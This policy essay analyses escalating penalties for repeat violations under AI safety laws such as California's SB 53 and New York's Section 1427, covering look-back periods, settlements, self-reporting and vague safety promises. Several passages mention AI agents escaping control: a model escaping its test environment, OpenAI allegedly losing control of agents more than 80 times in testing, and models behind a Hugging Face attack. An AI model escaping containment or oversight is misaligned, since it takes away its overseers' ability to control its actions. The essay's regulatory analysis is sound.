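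Counting releases gives developers a reason to call a new model an update. SB 53 limits this by also requiring a report for a "substantially modified" model, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial. If July's GPT-5.6 was much the same as June's preview, OpenAI made only two relevant releases, and the maximum under New York's stepped penalties falls from $7 million to $4 million.

### Which earlier violations should count

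The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) refers to a "first" and a "subsequent" violation without defining either, so courts must decide whether the two have to be similar. If they don't, one late quarterly summary triples the maximum penalty for every later violation. If they must be identical, a developer can breach each of its four main duties once and face only the first-offence maximum each time.

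Most regulators choose something in between. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the same or a similar breach, and American workplace inspectors look for a substantially similar hazard. The US Supreme Court applied a similar rule to punitive damages in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), holding that a court that punishes a company more for its past must make sure the new misconduct repeats the old. That ruling doesn't govern civil penalties, but a developer's lawyers would still cite it.

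Separating missed deadlines from broken safety promises, concealed incidents and false statements would be a natural way to group violations, but it would lead to a new argument in every case about which group a violation belongs to. For example, if a risk report leaves out an alarming result, the omission could be carelessness or deception.

Without a look-back period in New York, a violation in 2027 could still triple a penalty in 2047. This is hard on careful companies. Suppose the state penalises one in ten misses by the developer from earlier, which has eleven obligations a year and accidentally misses 5 percent of them. After ten years, the developer has a 42 percent chance of having a penalty on its record. With a three-year look-back period, the chance that it has a penalty that still counts is 15 percent at any given time.

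If the look-back period is too short, repeat offenders escape, especially when it is measured from one penalty to the next. Seven years separated the FTC's 2012 order against Facebook from the 2019 settlement, so a five-year period measured that way would have missed the repeat, even though the FTC alleged that Facebook breached the order within months. The period should therefore run from the final order to the date of the next violation, which also removes the incentive to drag out the second case. Five years seems reasonable on that basis. In a 2022 Justice Department memo, Lisa Monaco similarly told prosecutors to give less weight to civil cases more than five years old and criminal cases more than ten years old.

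Settlements raise a harder problem because companies settle most cases of this kind and usually admit nothing. Counting settlements as violations would give developers less reason to settle, but ignoring them would let a developer settle every time and remain a first offender. The no-contest plea in American criminal law is a useful compromise. The defendant accepts punishment without admitting guilt. The plea generally counts as a conviction when a court sentences a later crime, but the victim generally can't use it as an admission in a lawsuit. An AI law could treat settlements the same way. The drawback is that injured people would have to prove the violation themselves.

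### When does a second violation begin?

The difference between the last two columns of the table depends on whether a violation can count as a repeat if it happened before any earlier violation was punished. The Supreme Court addressed a similar question in *Deal v. United States* (1993). Thomas Deal robbed six banks in the Houston area with a gun, and one jury convicted him on every count. Federal law set five years for a first gun conviction and 20 for each "second or subsequent" one. The Court counted five of his six gun convictions as subsequent, although he had committed all six crimes before being punished for any of them, and upheld a sentence of 105 years. Congress changed the rule in 2018, so the higher sentence now applies only to a crime committed after an earlier conviction has become final.

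New York's wording allows the harsher reading, because the clause refers to a subsequent violation, not a subsequent penalty. The counterargument is that higher penalties for repeat violations should apply only to companies that have already been warned. OpenAI released all three models before the Midas Project published its complaint, and no court had interpreted the law.

Waiting for a final judgment before counting repeats is too lenient. If a developer makes six releases a year and the first case takes three years, it can break the law 18 times at the first-offence penalty. The most it could owe is $18 million, compared with $52 million if every violation after the first counted as a repeat. It would be better to start counting when the attorney general issues a formal notice, with later violations of the same kind treated as repeats if a court eventually upholds the notice. A developer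 that honestly disagreed with the state would then have to change its practice or risk the higher penalty, which is hard on a company that misreads an unclear law.

### Whose record is it?

A developer that fails to file a report in one state will usually fail to file it in the others, so the states need to decide whether to count each other's findings. Suppose California wins first, and New York and Illinois then treat its judgment as the first violation. The maximum penalty for a single omission would be $1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other two states, instead of $1 million in all three. The total would also depend on which state won first. A state should count another state's finding only if that finding concerned different conduct.

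Sharing records makes sense among states with similar laws. The European Commission already counts decisions by national competition authorities when it fines cartels. Relying on foreign findings made under different rules is riskier. The Russian judgments against Google are an extreme example of why a court might want to examine how another country reached its verdict, which takes time to do properly.

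If violations were recorded against a single legal entity, a developer could easily escape its record, even by accident. OpenAI's framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the EU's code of practice, while California's attorney general sued two other entities, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. A legislature could pool the violations of affiliated companies, as SB 53 already pools their revenue when it defines a large developer.

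After a merger, the record should follow the business that trains the models. Otherwise a developer could sell its laboratory to a new company and start with a clean record. But if buyers inherit every violation, a careful company may hesitate to take over a careless one, even though the takeover might improve it. In her memo, Monaco told prosecutors not to treat a company with a good record as a repeat offender merely because it had bought a troubled one, provided it fixed the problems promptly. An AI law could give the buyer a year to fix them.

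### Hiding violations

A developer that discovers its own violation has little reason to tell the state. If the fine is $1 million and an unreported violation has a 20 percent chance of being sanctioned, keeping quiet costs $200,000 on average, compared with $1 million for reporting it.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the remedy in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). The state should charge a company that reports itself slightly less than the expected fine if it kept quiet, here just under $200,000. The company then prefers to report, and the state saves the expense of investigating companies that have confessed. The company is no more tempted to break the rule, because a violation costs it about the same either way.

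Escalation upsets this bargain, because a confession also creates a record. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the state will penalise it again during the look-back period, and that a record would raise that later penalty by $2 million. Confessing then has an expected cost of $1 million before any fine, while keeping quiet has an expected cost of 20 percent of $2 million, or $400,000. The state would have to pay the developer $600,000 to make confession worthwhile.

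So a discount on the fine is not enough. The state could charge just under $400,000 for a self-reported violation and leave it off the record. Or it could charge $200,000 and count it as a fifth of a violation, so that five self-reported violations would equal one that the state found. Both options preserve the original deterrence. I think the fractional count is better, because a developer that reports a violation every few weeks would eventually become a repeat offender, though it would be harder to explain to a jury.

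The Environmental Protection Agency has offered something like this for decades. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it. The agency can still collect what the company gained from the violation, and it excludes companies that had the same or a closely related violation at that site in the previous three years. Recovering the gain is fair, but it would discourage developers from reporting the most profitable AI violations. No developer will report an early release and give up the $6 million it earned to avoid an expected fine of $400,000. Self-reporting can bring in late filings and honest mistakes, but probably little else.

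It also cannot make up for weak detection, since the discount has to grow as the chance of sanction falls. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complains that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law bans retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous channels for reporting them, which should improve detection a little.

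Regulators should treat incidents separately from violations. A model can escape its test environment even if the developer followed every rule, and a developer that expects each incident report to count against it will define "incident" as narrowly as it can. SB 53 offers some protection from publicity because the state's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

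The dispute between California and OpenAI shows how hard it is to count violations without details of each incident. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of those events, if any, violated its safety framework. A legislature could require developers to log every such event and open the log to inspectors, with the full penalty for any event they leave out. The log would be a tempting target for hackers, and inspectors would need the expertise to read it.

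### Promising less

Because each developer writes its own framework, it can also avoid violations by making vague promises that are hard to break. Suppose a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of accidentally breaking any specific promise, and a 50 percent chance of a penalty if it does. Each specific promise then carries an expected penalty of $25,000 a year at New York's cap for a first violation, and $75,000 at the cap for later ones. Those are small sums for OpenAI, so the fear of a public finding is probably the stronger motive for keeping promises vague.

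An earlier dispute suggests that vague rules can help a developer contest an alleged violation. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with high cyber risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also operate independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

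Three months later OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework remains in force, and OpenAI says it includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Having two documents may limit what the state can punish. If only the newer one is the legal framework, OpenAI could break a promise in the older one without breaching the duty to follow its framework, although the ban on misleading statements might still apply. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, which the state could cite to argue that both count. There is no evidence that OpenAI separated them to avoid fines. Its stated reason is that the older document doesn't depend on legal definitions of risk or computing thresholds.

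The evidence that developers weakened their frameworks in 2026 is suggestive at best. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who said in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause their development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting that policy by August. The timing is suspicious because OpenAI may have just broken the policy. But OpenAI was also adding monitoring that requires about 20 percent extra computing power, which suggests that it wasn't only trying to promise less.

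In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. If so, developers object less to strict promises when their rivals have to make them too, which is an argument for a common minimum.

California could set that minimum by specifying which risks a framework must cover and how precisely it must state its thresholds. Ziosi lists the required level of detail among the choices the state still has to make. Requiring more detail makes violations easier to identify, but it takes away some of the flexibility that companies were meant to gain by writing their own rules. Officials may also lock in tests that are out of date within a year.

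Two smaller changes would be less burdensome. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it. A legislature could instead require 30 days' notice before any change that weakens a promise, while letting stronger safeguards take effect at once. The developer and the state would sometimes disagree about which kind of change it was. Courts could also interpret an unclear promise against the company that wrote it, as they often do with contracts. On its own, that rule would encourage developers to promise nothing, so it works only alongside a minimum standard.

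### Fighting the first finding

A step schedule makes the first case matter much more to a developer than its fine alone would suggest. Suppose a developer expects two more penalties during the look-back period. Losing the first case costs it up to $1 million now and $4 million later. If good lawyers can cut its chance of losing from 80 to 40 percent, they are worth $2 million to the developer, compared with $400,000 under a flat cap of $1 million.

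The state has to match that effort to collect at most $1 million. California's attorney general gives a discouraging account of the state's experience with OpenAI. The complaint describes the company's response to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

A discount for accepting a finding early would help. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes 30 percent off a fine if a firm settles at the first stage. But 30 percent off a $1 million fine saves a developer only $300,000, far less than the $4 million cost of a record, so the discount would have to apply to the record too, perhaps by letting the violation expire after two clean years instead of five. An innocent developer might then accept a finding because that is cheaper than a trial.

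Officials may also be reluctant to make a first finding if the consequences seem too heavy for a minor lapse. They can instead send a private warning or settle under another law, which leaves the developer's record clean. Pho reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack, so California's choice of other laws in November isn't evidence of such reluctance. Even so, the hack wouldn't add to a future count of violations under SB 53.

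California prosecutors often let drunk drivers plead guilty to reckless driving instead, which carries a lighter sentence. Under state law, such a plea still counts as an earlier offence if alcohol was involved and the driver is caught driving drunk again. An AI law could likewise count a settlement under any law as a first violation if the developer's conduct would have breached the AI law. Developers would then bargain over how the settlement describes their conduct, so a judge would need to check the description.

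A legislature could also make inaction more visible by requiring the attorney general to answer each well-supported complaint within, say, 90 days, and to publish the reasons for not suing. That would have required a public answer to the Midas Project's complaint by mid-December. The requirement would also take staff time, and an office that has to decide quickly may clear a developer it would have sued after a longer investigation.
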